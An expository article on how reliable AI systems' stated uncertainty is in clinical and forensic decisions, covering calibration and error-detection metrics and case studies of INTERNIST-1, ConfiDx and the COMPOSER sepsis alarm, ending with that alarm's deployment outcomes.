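# How far an AI system's stated uncertainty can be trusted in medical and forensic decisions

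## What an AI system's stated uncertainty can and cannot mean

Diagnostic AI systems use evidence about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory values or an X-ray, to suggest a likely disease or estimate a risk. In forensic work, face recognition software compares a video still with stored photographs, and DNA software assesses whether a suspect contributed to a mixed sample. Both kinds of system make mistakes, and many indicate how uncertain an answer is. Stated uncertainty means any such indication, whether it is a probability, a confidence word, a flag or a refusal to answer.

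A clinician or investigator who reads an AI system's answer and its stated uncertainty can accept the answer, set it aside, or find out more. Finding out more is useful when there is missing information, meaning a fact absent from the system's input that would change its answer or its confidence. A drug the patient forgot to mention or a blood test nobody ordered can be such a fact. The standard measures of stated uncertainty assess only whether its numbers are accurate, not whether it gives any sign of missing information.

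### The forms stated uncertainty takes

| Form | Example | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Pneumonia: 60% | Of the cases with this figure, about 60% have pneumonia | Whether a further test would move the figure |
| Verbalized confidence | A language model writes that it is 90% confident | The same as a probability, provided the written numbers match frequencies | Whether the number varies with the case at all |
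| Abstention | The system withholds its diagnosis and tells the user so | The case fell short of the system's threshold for answering | Why it fell short |
| Rejection of poor input | The system returns a blurred retinal photograph ungraded | The input failed a quality check | Whether the patient has the disease |
| Flag for an unexplained finding | A mark on a rash that the leading diagnosis does not account for | One finding does not fit the answer | Whether the finding matters, and whether other facts are absent |

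A conventional classifier computes its probability internally, whereas a language model produces verbalized confidence as text alongside its answer. Abstention usually occurs when a numerical score crosses a threshold, so faults in the score affect when the system abstains. Some designs set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past cases to limit the error rate. A flag is more specific than these other forms because it directs the reader to a particular finding, but that finding is already in the input. For example, a flag on an unexplained rash may prompt a useful question without identifying the fact that would answer it.

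In forensic work, a similarity score measures how alike two images are, and a likelihood ratio gives how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Neither is the probability that the suspect is the person sought.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 each, of which about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level of confidence *p*:

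$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No practical system achieves this exactly. Nor can an evaluator compute it directly from a finite set of cases, since few of them share precisely the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore works with groups. The evaluator sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with more weight for the fuller bins:

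$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and 65 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Since the bins are the same size, the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.075, where 0 is the best possible value.

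Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much smaller and older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. A correction with a single adjustable parameter worked well on most of their datasets. Developers can therefore often correct this kind of miscalibration easily, if they have representative cases to fit the correction to.

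*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that ECE depends on the number of bins. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide poor calibration in some cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a medical language model that was right every time under most test conditions, with mean confidence typically between 75% and 85%, so it was mildly underconfident overall. When signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, yet its mean confidence was still 72.8%. Nine trials are far too few to estimate its accuracy reliably. But a clinician would want confidence to fall when the evidence conflicts, and an overall figure would have hidden how little it fell.

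The Brier score dispenses with bins. For each of *N* answers it takes the confidence *c*, sets *z* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

An answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Because the score mixes several properties, evaluators often split it with a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and which *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) lists among the usual tools for medical confidence:

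$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy at each confidence level differs from the overall accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the system is right overall, which adjusting its confidence cannot change.

### Error detection and coverage

If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 diagnoses and 800 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But the 200 patients with wrong diagnoses have the same score as everyone else, so a clinician can't use the score to identify them. With time to recheck 200 cases, the clinician might as well choose them at random, and would find about 40 of the errors.

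A second system also gets 800 right, but it states 95% confidence in 700 of the cases (665 of them right) and 45% in the other 300 (135 right). Its ECE is also zero. The clinician who rechecks 200 cases from the low-confidence group now finds about 110 errors. The Brier score is 0.16 for the first system and about 0.11 for the second, and the difference comes entirely from resolution.

The second system has error detection, which the first lacks. This means its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The first system scores 0.5 and the second about 0.83. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned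 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same degenerate case, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5, as a reason to report both measures.

Some real systems come close to this case. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compared ways of obtaining verbalized confidence on questions about medical images. Methods that kept confidence near the average accuracy had low ECE but separated right from wrong answers poorly. One of them, SteerConf, reached an AUROC of 0.693 with the model MedGemma, against 0.926 for the paper's own method. That comparison deserves some caution because the developers were testing their own method against rivals. But on questions that the models answered correctly only about 20% of the time, every method, including the paper's own, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance level.

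The choice of confidence signal can matter even where ECE shows no difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found statistically indistinguishable ECEs of 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for a signal based on consensus in the model's behavior. These pooled ECEs come from different sets of questions for each signal, so they can be compared only roughly. The consensus signal had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence.

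Training a model for better calibration does not necessarily improve error detection. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for stating confidence that matched its results. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. They suggest this is because the model produced only a handful of high confidence values, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a low value that the model almost never produces. Before training, fewer than 5% of responses from the three small models they examined carried confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high confidence. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one,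 but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

These figures come from small models on mathematics problems and may not carry over to larger systems or to medicine. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result on other question sets, where higher confidence went with higher accuracy. But average confidence was 88%, and it varied too little with the difficulty of the task.

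Good error detection cannot replace calibration, because AUROC, which measures error detection, depends only on how the cases are ranked. A system that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would trust its wrong answers almost as much as its right ones.

How well a system detects its own errors determines how much work a developer can safely leave to it. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, reports coverage at fixed levels of risk, which shows how many answers the system can handle alone while accuracy stays above a target. With a target of 95%, the second system above can answer its 700 high-confidence cases and abstain on the rest, for a coverage of 70%. No confidence threshold would help the first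 system, which can only answer all 1,000 cases at 80% accuracy or none. An accuracy figure for a system that abstains therefore means little without its coverage, because a developer can usually raise accuracy by handing more of the hard cases to people.

### Doubt that a further test could remove

A calibrated probability does not show whether the model lacks information that an available test would provide. Suppose a model gives 60% for pneumonia on the basis of symptoms and a chest X-ray, without a blood test. Among 100 such patients, 60 have pneumonia, so the figure is calibrated. Suppose also that the blood test would raise the figure to 90% for 50 of these patients, of whom 45 have pneumonia, and lower it to 30% for the other 50, of whom 15 have it. A second model also gives a calibrated 60%, for another disease, but no available test would change that figure for any patient.

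Without the blood test, a clinician who starts antibiotics at any probability above 50% would give them to all 100 patients with suspected pneumonia, 40 of them needlessly. With the test, the clinician would treat 50, five of them needlessly, and would know to keep watching the other 50, 15 of whom do have pneumonia. With the second disease, waiting for more tests would only lose time. The test's value also depends on the clinician's threshold for treatment. A clinician who treats at any probability above 20% would treat all 100 suspected pneumonia patients with or without the test.

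*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a similar problem. A calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. The paper is concerned with distinctions that the classifier could have drawn from its input. In the pneumonia example, the input lacks the information needed to tell the patients apart, so even a model that made perfect use of it would give every one of them 60%.

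*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out a standard distinction that seems well suited to this purpose. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as when nobody can know the result of a coin toss beforehand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. The paper also shows that a single probability cannot express this difference, because the probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown.

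Epistemic, or "reducible", uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training cases would reduce, so it is not the same as uncertainty from missing information about a patient. *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, which more measurements on each case would shrink, at least on average. For that reason, the paper does not call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. By this scheme, the doubt about pneumonia is aleatoric for a model without the blood test, because a million more records of the same kind would leave its answer at 60%. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) also classes missing values in a patient's record as aleatoric, along with measurement noise. A clinician who learned that a model's uncertainty was "irreducible" could therefore make a serious mistake by concluding that no test would help.

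In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives a proof in which a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the answer in one region, but all the training data come from another region where the bit has no effect. More data from that other region never reduce the uncertainty, but one observation from the region where the bit matters removes it entirely. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kinds of data someone can collect. For a clinician, this suggests treating doubt as reducible if somebody could obtain a fact about the patient that would change the system's estimate, and as irreducible if no available test would.

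Two common refinements do not supply what the single figure leaves out. The first is an interval around the risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, a tool for traumatic brain injury, which puts one hypothetical patient's risk of death or severe disability at 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. They recommend such intervals with good reason, since a doctor who saw a range from 0.081 to 0.891 would know not to rely on the estimate. The interval shows how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had drawn another sample of patients, but not how far a test outside the model would move it. The second refinement is to train several networks and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that in two kinds of training this disagreement reflects the training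 procedure instead of the lack of knowledge. In any case, ten models that all lack the blood test result could agree on 60%.

When a case is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the system was built on, the system may have no basis for its confidence figure. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, argues that developers should have to show that uncertainty rises on such cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may instead confidently give a low risk of malignancy, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

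That clinician's response is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

Any diagnostic or forensic system that states its uncertainty therefore raises the questions of whether that uncertainty reflects missing information and whether the person who reads it acts on it correctly.

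## Flags for unexplained findings: from INTERNIST-1 to ConfiDx

A program can identify unexplained findings if it has a record of what each disease can cause. It removes the patient's findings that the leading diagnosis accounts for, and the rest are unexplained. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine that a University of Pittsburgh team built in the 1970s, worked this way. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the program's rules in enough detail to work through by hand.

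### How INTERNIST-1 scored a diagnosis

INTERNIST-1's knowledge base held profiles of over 500 diseases. Each profile listed the symptoms, signs, test results and risk factors associated with the disease, drawn from a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. Each finding in a profile was scored for evoking strength, from 0 to 5, and frequency, from 1 to 5. Evoking strength measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease as its cause, and frequency measured how often patients with the disease had the finding.

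A third number, import, rated from 1 to 5 how much a finding needs an explanation in any patient, regardless of the disease. Myers's examples in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* are a massively enlarged spleen, with an import of 5, and loss of appetite, with an import of 1. The team set all three numbers by judgment after reviewing the literature, which rarely contained usable statistics.

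For each disease that could explain at least one finding, the program kept four lists:

- findings the patient had and the disease explained
- findings the disease can cause but the patient was known not to have
- findings the patient had but the disease did not explain
- findings in the disease's profile about which nobody had entered anything

The first three lists determined the disease's score, on this scale:

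| Level | Credit for an explained finding (by evoking strength) | Penalty for an absent finding (by frequency) | Penalty for an unexplained finding (by import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease also earned a bonus if the knowledge base linked it to a diagnosis the program had already made.

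Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and a swollen knee, but no fever. With made-up levels for each finding, converted to points on the program's real scale, three diseases might score as follows:

| Finding | Hepatitis | Gallstones | Gout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice (import 4) | +40 | +10 | −20 |
| Enlarged liver (import 3) | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Swollen knee (import 4) | −20 | −20 | +20 |
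| No fever | −7 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 23 | −24 | −14 |

With hepatitis in the lead, the program then had to separate its competitors from diseases the patient might also have. It treated two diseases as competitors if every finding that one left unexplained was also left unexplained by the other. Hepatitis leaves only the knee unexplained, while gallstones leave the knee and the liver, so these two compete. Gout explains the knee but not the jaundice, so the patient could have both it and hepatitis, and the program set gout aside for the moment.

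To conclude a diagnosis, the program required a lead of at least 90 points over the nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that is conclusive for one disease. Hepatitis leads gallstones by only 47 points, so the program would ask about findings that point strongly to hepatitis. Suppose the user reports a positive antibody test that adds 40 points to hepatitis and takes 10 from gallstones. The lead rises to 97, and the program concludes hepatitis. It then sets aside the jaundice, liver and antibody findings and starts again with the knee. Without the penalties for the liver findings, gout scores 16 and becomes the leading candidate. If the knee's import had been 2 or less, the program would have stopped and left it unexplained.

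INTERNIST-1 showed the user its unexplained findings in a list headed "DISREGARDING". In a sample case published by Miller and colleagues, the first list had 15 entries, including a flapping tremor and raised blood ammonia. The program diagnosed chronic active hepatitis and later hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance due to liver disease, which explained both the tremor and the ammonia.

INTERNIST-1 came closest to identifying missing information with its list of profile findings that had no entry, which it used to choose its questions. But it did not subtract points from a diagnosis for unknown facts. In the sample case, the program was about to ask for a spinal fluid result, but nobody had taken a sample. It had no useful questions left, so it relaxed its criteria and concluded hepatic encephalopathy. The program could therefore reach a firm conclusion without warning that a test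 was missing. When it still could not choose between candidates, it ranked them and reported that it could not resolve the diagnosis.

### The test on published cases

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. These 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. They compared the program's diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct if the right disease was at the top of an unresolved list.

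| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. It made fewer definitive wrong diagnoses than either group, but the team still judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

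These results come from a test of diagnosis, so they are little help in judging how useful the list of unexplained findings was. The team excluded cases with diagnoses outside the knowledge base because the program could not have reached them. That is reasonable in a test of diagnosis, but the team estimated that the knowledge base covered only 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. A flag would matter most for patients with the other diseases, because important findings ought to remain unexplained in their cases.

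### False flags and missed ones

In INTERNIST-1, "unexplained" meant only that the disease's profile did not list the finding. Myers warns that if a profile omitted a finding the disease does cause, the finding counted against the correct diagnosis. In the example above, suppose hepatitis had caused the swollen knee, but its profile omitted that finding. Hepatitis would lose 20 points, and the program would search for a second disease that the patient did not have.

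According to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), the team added a finding to a disease profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it. This rule excluded poorly supported links, but also rare effects that only one group had described. Each profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time work and a review of 50 to 250 articles. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1–3% a year, so even a complete profile would gradually develop gaps.

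A wrong link causes the opposite error by removing a flag that the doctor needed. In one test case, INTERNIST-1 attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on that condition but does not result from it, so the program should have searched for another cause. The profiles did not distinguish between what leads to a disease and what follows from it. The program wrongly attributed findings to a diagnosis six times in the evaluation, and this was the most serious weakness found there. It also could not undo a conclusion that later evidence contradicted.

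Even a correct link between a disease and a finding can hide a second disease. The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis includes fever, with an evoking strength of 0 because so many diseases cause it. Once the program had concluded alcoholic hepatitis, it would treat a fever from an unrelated infection as explained. Diseases that affect many organs posed a similar risk because their long profiles could account for so many findings. Myers reports that these diseases had an unfair advantage over localized ones until the team divided them into parts. The program also could not flag a finding that nobody had entered.

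Miller and colleagues proposed reorganizing the knowledge base around causes, so that a disease could explain a finding only through a confirmed intermediate state. Pople worked on a successor program that needed much more detailed disease profiles. But Myers had already put ten years of work into the existing profiles and, as Miller recalls, said he could not put in another hundred.

### ConfiDx and unmet diagnostic criteria

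Language models avoid much of this manual work because they can read clinical notes directly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained four open 70-billion-parameter models to make a diagnosis from a note and judge whether the note contains enough evidence for that diagnosis. They call the trained models ConfiDx.

INTERNIST-1 listed facts in the record that the diagnosis did not explain. ConfiDx instead reports facts that the diagnosis requires but the record does not contain, so it would not alert a doctor to a rash that the diagnosis leaves unexplained.

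The model was trained on four tasks: naming the disease, citing the evidence for it, labeling that evidence as sufficient or insufficient, and stating which diagnostic criterion lacked support. The criteria came from professional associations' guidelines, and the team left out diseases without clear criteria. In an example from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues (2025), the correct diagnosis is acute liver failure, which requires that the patient has no history of cirrhosis. Before training, one of the models diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and labeled the evidence sufficient. After training, it diagnosed acute liver failure, cited brain swelling, abnormal blood tests and the recent onset of symptoms, and reported that the note had insufficient evidence about earlier cirrhosis. A doctor can then check the patient's history, since a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis could cause the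 same findings.

The main dataset consisted of 24,367 notes from a Boston hospital on 12 diseases, of which 17,057 were for training. Software agents based on language models marked most of the evidence in the notes. The team made half of the notes incomplete by masking some of that evidence, and experts checked that the diagnosis still held. The team also tested ConfiDx on six diseases that were not in its training data and on notes from the University of Minnesota. Ranges in the table cover the four models.

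| Measure | Diseases in the training data | Six new diseases | Minnesota notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes that ConfiDx recognized | 59–66% | 47% on average | 50% on average |
| Gaps in the evidence that it explained correctly | 21–25% | 14–19% | 16% on average |

Before training, the best of the four models recognized 5.7% of the incomplete notes in the main test, so the improvement is large. But ConfiDx was much better at detecting that something was missing than at identifying what it was. Physicians gave about half of its explanations for 100 incomplete notes a 1 or 2 out of 5.

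ConfiDx also flagged some complete notes. Zhou and colleagues report a best F1 score of 0.709, which combines the share of incomplete notes that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If this score belongs to the model that flagged 66% of the incomplete notes, about 77% of that model's flags were correct and it wrongly flagged about 20% of complete notes.

Those figures come from a test in which half of the notes were incomplete. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which information was missing in 13.6% of primary care visits. If the model performed equally well on 1,000 notes that were incomplete at that rate, it would flag about 89 of the 136 incomplete notes and 171 of the 864 complete ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because the survey did not define missing information by diagnostic criteria and the model learned from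 hospital notes. Masked text may also be easier or harder to notice than a fact that nobody wrote down.

ConfiDx did better on 20 published case reports, where it correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 80–90% of cases. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, scored between 45% and 65%, but they are now several generations old, and with only 20 cases, each case changes a score by five percentage points. Every model received the correct diagnosis and its criteria, which probably made the task easier, because a model that has picked the wrong disease will check the note against the wrong criteria.

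### What the clinician study measured

*Uncertainty-Aware LLM Enhances Explainable Diagnosis*, a HealthManagement.org summary of the research, reports that ConfiDx improved clinicians' recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% and their explanations of it by 26%. Both figures match the paper, which gives the second as 26.3%. The summary omits the study's size and design, which limit what can be concluded from the figures.

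Both gains come from two experts, one in hepatology and one in emergency medicine, who gave joint answers on 200 stored notes about the six new diseases. The experts first made their own diagnosis, which the researchers entered into ConfiDx. The experts then saw the model's output and reconsidered. Zhou and colleagues measured how well the experts' answers matched the dataset's labels for whether evidence was missing and, if so, which evidence. The percentages are probably relative gains, like most others in the paper. The researchers describe no comparison in which experts reconsidered without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look itself.

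Sui, Rosen and colleagues write in *The value of doubt* (2026) that the approach helps physicians recognize and explain uncertainty in patient care. The study supports this only indirectly, because the experts treated no patients and did not have to decide whether to order a test.

ConfiDx did not make the experts' diagnoses substantially more accurate, although its disagreement with them was a useful warning. It disagreed with their initial diagnosis in 42 of the 200 cases, and the experts were wrong in 28 of those. They were wrong in only 10 of the 158 cases where it agreed. Disagreement therefore flagged 28 of their 38 errors, but the experts apparently corrected few of them. The model's own diagnosis may often have been wrong in those cases too, in which case its disagreement would have signalled an error without supplying the right answer.

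### Computed and written flags

INTERNIST-1's flags were easy to check. The same entries always produced the same list of unexplained findings, and a doctor who doubted a flag could look up the disease's profile. If the profile had a gap, correcting it once fixed the problem for every later patient. The program also weighted each unexplained finding by how important it was to explain, while ConfiDx identifies an unmet criterion without indicating how much it matters.

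This precision required a great deal of manual work, including from the user, who had to enter findings in the program's exact vocabulary. ConfiDx can recognize that "three weeks of polyuria and polydipsia" (heavy urination and thirst) meets a criterion for diabetes, however the doctor phrases it. But if it overlooks a gap, developers have no single entry to correct and would have to retrain it or add a separate check. It also learned to label the evidence and to explain the label as separate tasks, so the explanation may not be the reason for the label.

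A clinician can still check a written flag by looking for the fact it names. The absence of a flag is harder to check and easier to misread. ConfiDx failed to flag about half of the incomplete notes on the new diseases, so a clinician should not assume that an unflagged record is complete.

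## A sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate": COMPOSER

INTERNIST-1 and ConfiDx assess a case when a doctor asks them to. A hospital alarm instead checks every patient at regular intervals, and staff notice it only when it goes off, so they may not know if it withholds an answer.

Sepsis, a common target for these alarms, is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts. But sepsis alarms often go off for patients who do not have it, and staff who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called COMPOSER that labels patients "indeterminate", instead of giving them a risk score, when they are unlike those in its training data.

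### The three modules

COMPOSER uses 40 routine variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. It makes a new prediction every hour.

The input module deals with old and missing values. If nobody has repeated a test, the model keeps the last result, and if nobody has done the test at all, it fills in an average. It then multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the hours δ since the measurement:

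$$f(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right)$$

The model learns a separate α for each variable during training. With α = 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. Because the model expresses every value as a distance from the average, a lower weight moves an old result closer to the average. A small neural network then condenses the weighted values into a shorter profile of the patient.

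The team wanted the model to account for the age of a test result without learning from how often staff order tests. Staff test sicker patients more often, but testing habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relied on the timing of tests might fail at another hospital.

The conformal module compares the patient's profile with stored profiles of earlier patients. If the new profile is similar enough, the prediction module, another small network, turns it into a risk score between 0 and 1. Otherwise, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour.

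### How the model recognizes an unfamiliar patient

The comparison uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is by the standards of known ones. COMPOSER has two reference sets of the same size, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each profile *H*, the model calculates a strangeness score η from its cosine similarity to all the others, which is 1 for two profiles that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common:

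$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert \, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

Suppose each set has 100 members, and a new patient's average similarity to the sepsis cases is 0.2. The patient's strangeness is then −20. If most of the sepsis cases have an average similarity of 0.7 to the rest, they score around −70, which is much less strange. The model counts how many members of the set are at least as strange as the new patient and divides by the size of the set to get a p-value. If only three sepsis cases score −20 or higher, the p-value is 0.03.

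The model repeats this with the other set and gives a risk score if either p-value is above 0.05. Three made-up patients show the possible results:

| Patient | p-value, sepsis set | p-value, non-sepsis set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | Risk score |
| B | 0.12 | 0.30 | Risk score |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indeterminate |

COMPOSER still gives patient B a score, even though B resembles both groups and so might be the hardest case for a doctor to judge. It labels only patient C, who resembles neither group, indeterminate.

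The threshold of 0.05 limits how often the test rejects a patient from the same population as the reference set, not how often the predictions are wrong. This holds only if the set is a representative sample, but the team selected its reference cases by trying different limits on missing data and prediction error. It kept the combination that performed best on a measure that penalizes missed sepsis more than false alarms.

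### Results on stored records

Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at the University of California San Diego and Emory University. The model made over 6 million hourly predictions. It labeled as indeterminate about 20% of the predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. The label was more common in intensive care (25–28% for patients without sepsis and 12–14% for patients with it) than in emergency departments (14–16% and 7–10%).

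The "indeterminate" label rarely covered the whole period in which a sepsis warning would have been useful. In the median cohort, the model labeled every relevant hour indeterminate for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis. The share was this low because new measurements can allow the model to score a patient it had labeled indeterminate an hour earlier.

COMPOSER raised 85.5% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network in Emory's intensive care units, and 77.9% fewer in the emergency departments. In an intensive care unit with 20 beds, that would mean fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six (0.043 per patient-hour instead of 0.296). Still, only 13–38% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, depending on the cohort. About half of the false alarms were for patients who had other serious problems, such as an infection without organ damage, or who developed sepsis later.

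The paper attributes the reduction in false alarms to the indeterminate label, but the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's input module, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In intensive care, the label excluded roughly a quarter of the hours from patients without sepsis. To explain the whole reduction, those hours would have had to contain about 85% of the ordinary network's false alarms. This is possible if strange input causes most false alarms, but the input module probably accounts for some of the reduction. Testing COMPOSER with and without its conformal module would show how much the label contributes.

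### What the label detects

An indeterminate label means that the patient's profile is unfamiliar. Staff may have entered a temperature incorrectly, the record may have too many gaps, or the patient may have a combination of results that was rare at the developers' hospitals. The label does not distinguish between these causes, although each calls for a different response: correcting the entry, ordering tests, or relying on clinical judgment.

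The "indeterminate" label is also poor at detecting a single missing test. If nobody has measured a patient's blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis, COMPOSER fills in an average value. The model may then give a low risk score even though the real value would have raised it. Many missing values together are more likely to trigger the label, because the team limited the amount of missing data in the reference cases.

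Shashikumar and colleagues recognize that a record with many gaps can produce a low score and false reassurance, and they present the "indeterminate" label as protection against this. But they write that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They propose dividing the label into categories by risk score and amount of missing data, each with its own recommendation, such as ordering more laboratory tests.

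### What the nurse sees

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two San Diego emergency departments used COMPOSER. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert showed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already in progress, or that they would tell a doctor immediately. The paper doesn't describe any message for patients COMPOSER labelled indeterminate.

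On this description, a nurse who saw no alert could not tell a low score from an indeterminate one. The alert might also be missing because a colleague had answered an earlier one, which silenced the system for 8 or 12 hours. COMPOSER withheld its score in indeterminate cases, but this was not full abstention because users were not notified. Clinicians can misread an explicit refusal too, but they can at least respond to it.

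The development figures allow a rough estimate of how misleading this silence could be. If 40 of every 1,000 patient-hours in intensive care fell in the period before sepsis, then at the published rates about 5 of those 40 hours would be indeterminate, along with about 250 of the other 960. Around 2% of indeterminate hours would precede sepsis, compared with about 1% of hours with a low score. Someone who assumed that an indeterminate patient was at low risk would usually be right, but would be wrong about twice as often as with a patient the model had scored as low risk.

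### The San Diego deployment

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the nearly two years before the alert went live on December 7, 2022, with 1,152 from the five months after. They used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, adjusting for season, patient numbers, age, severity of illness and COVID-19, among other factors.

| Outcome | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed after |
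|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

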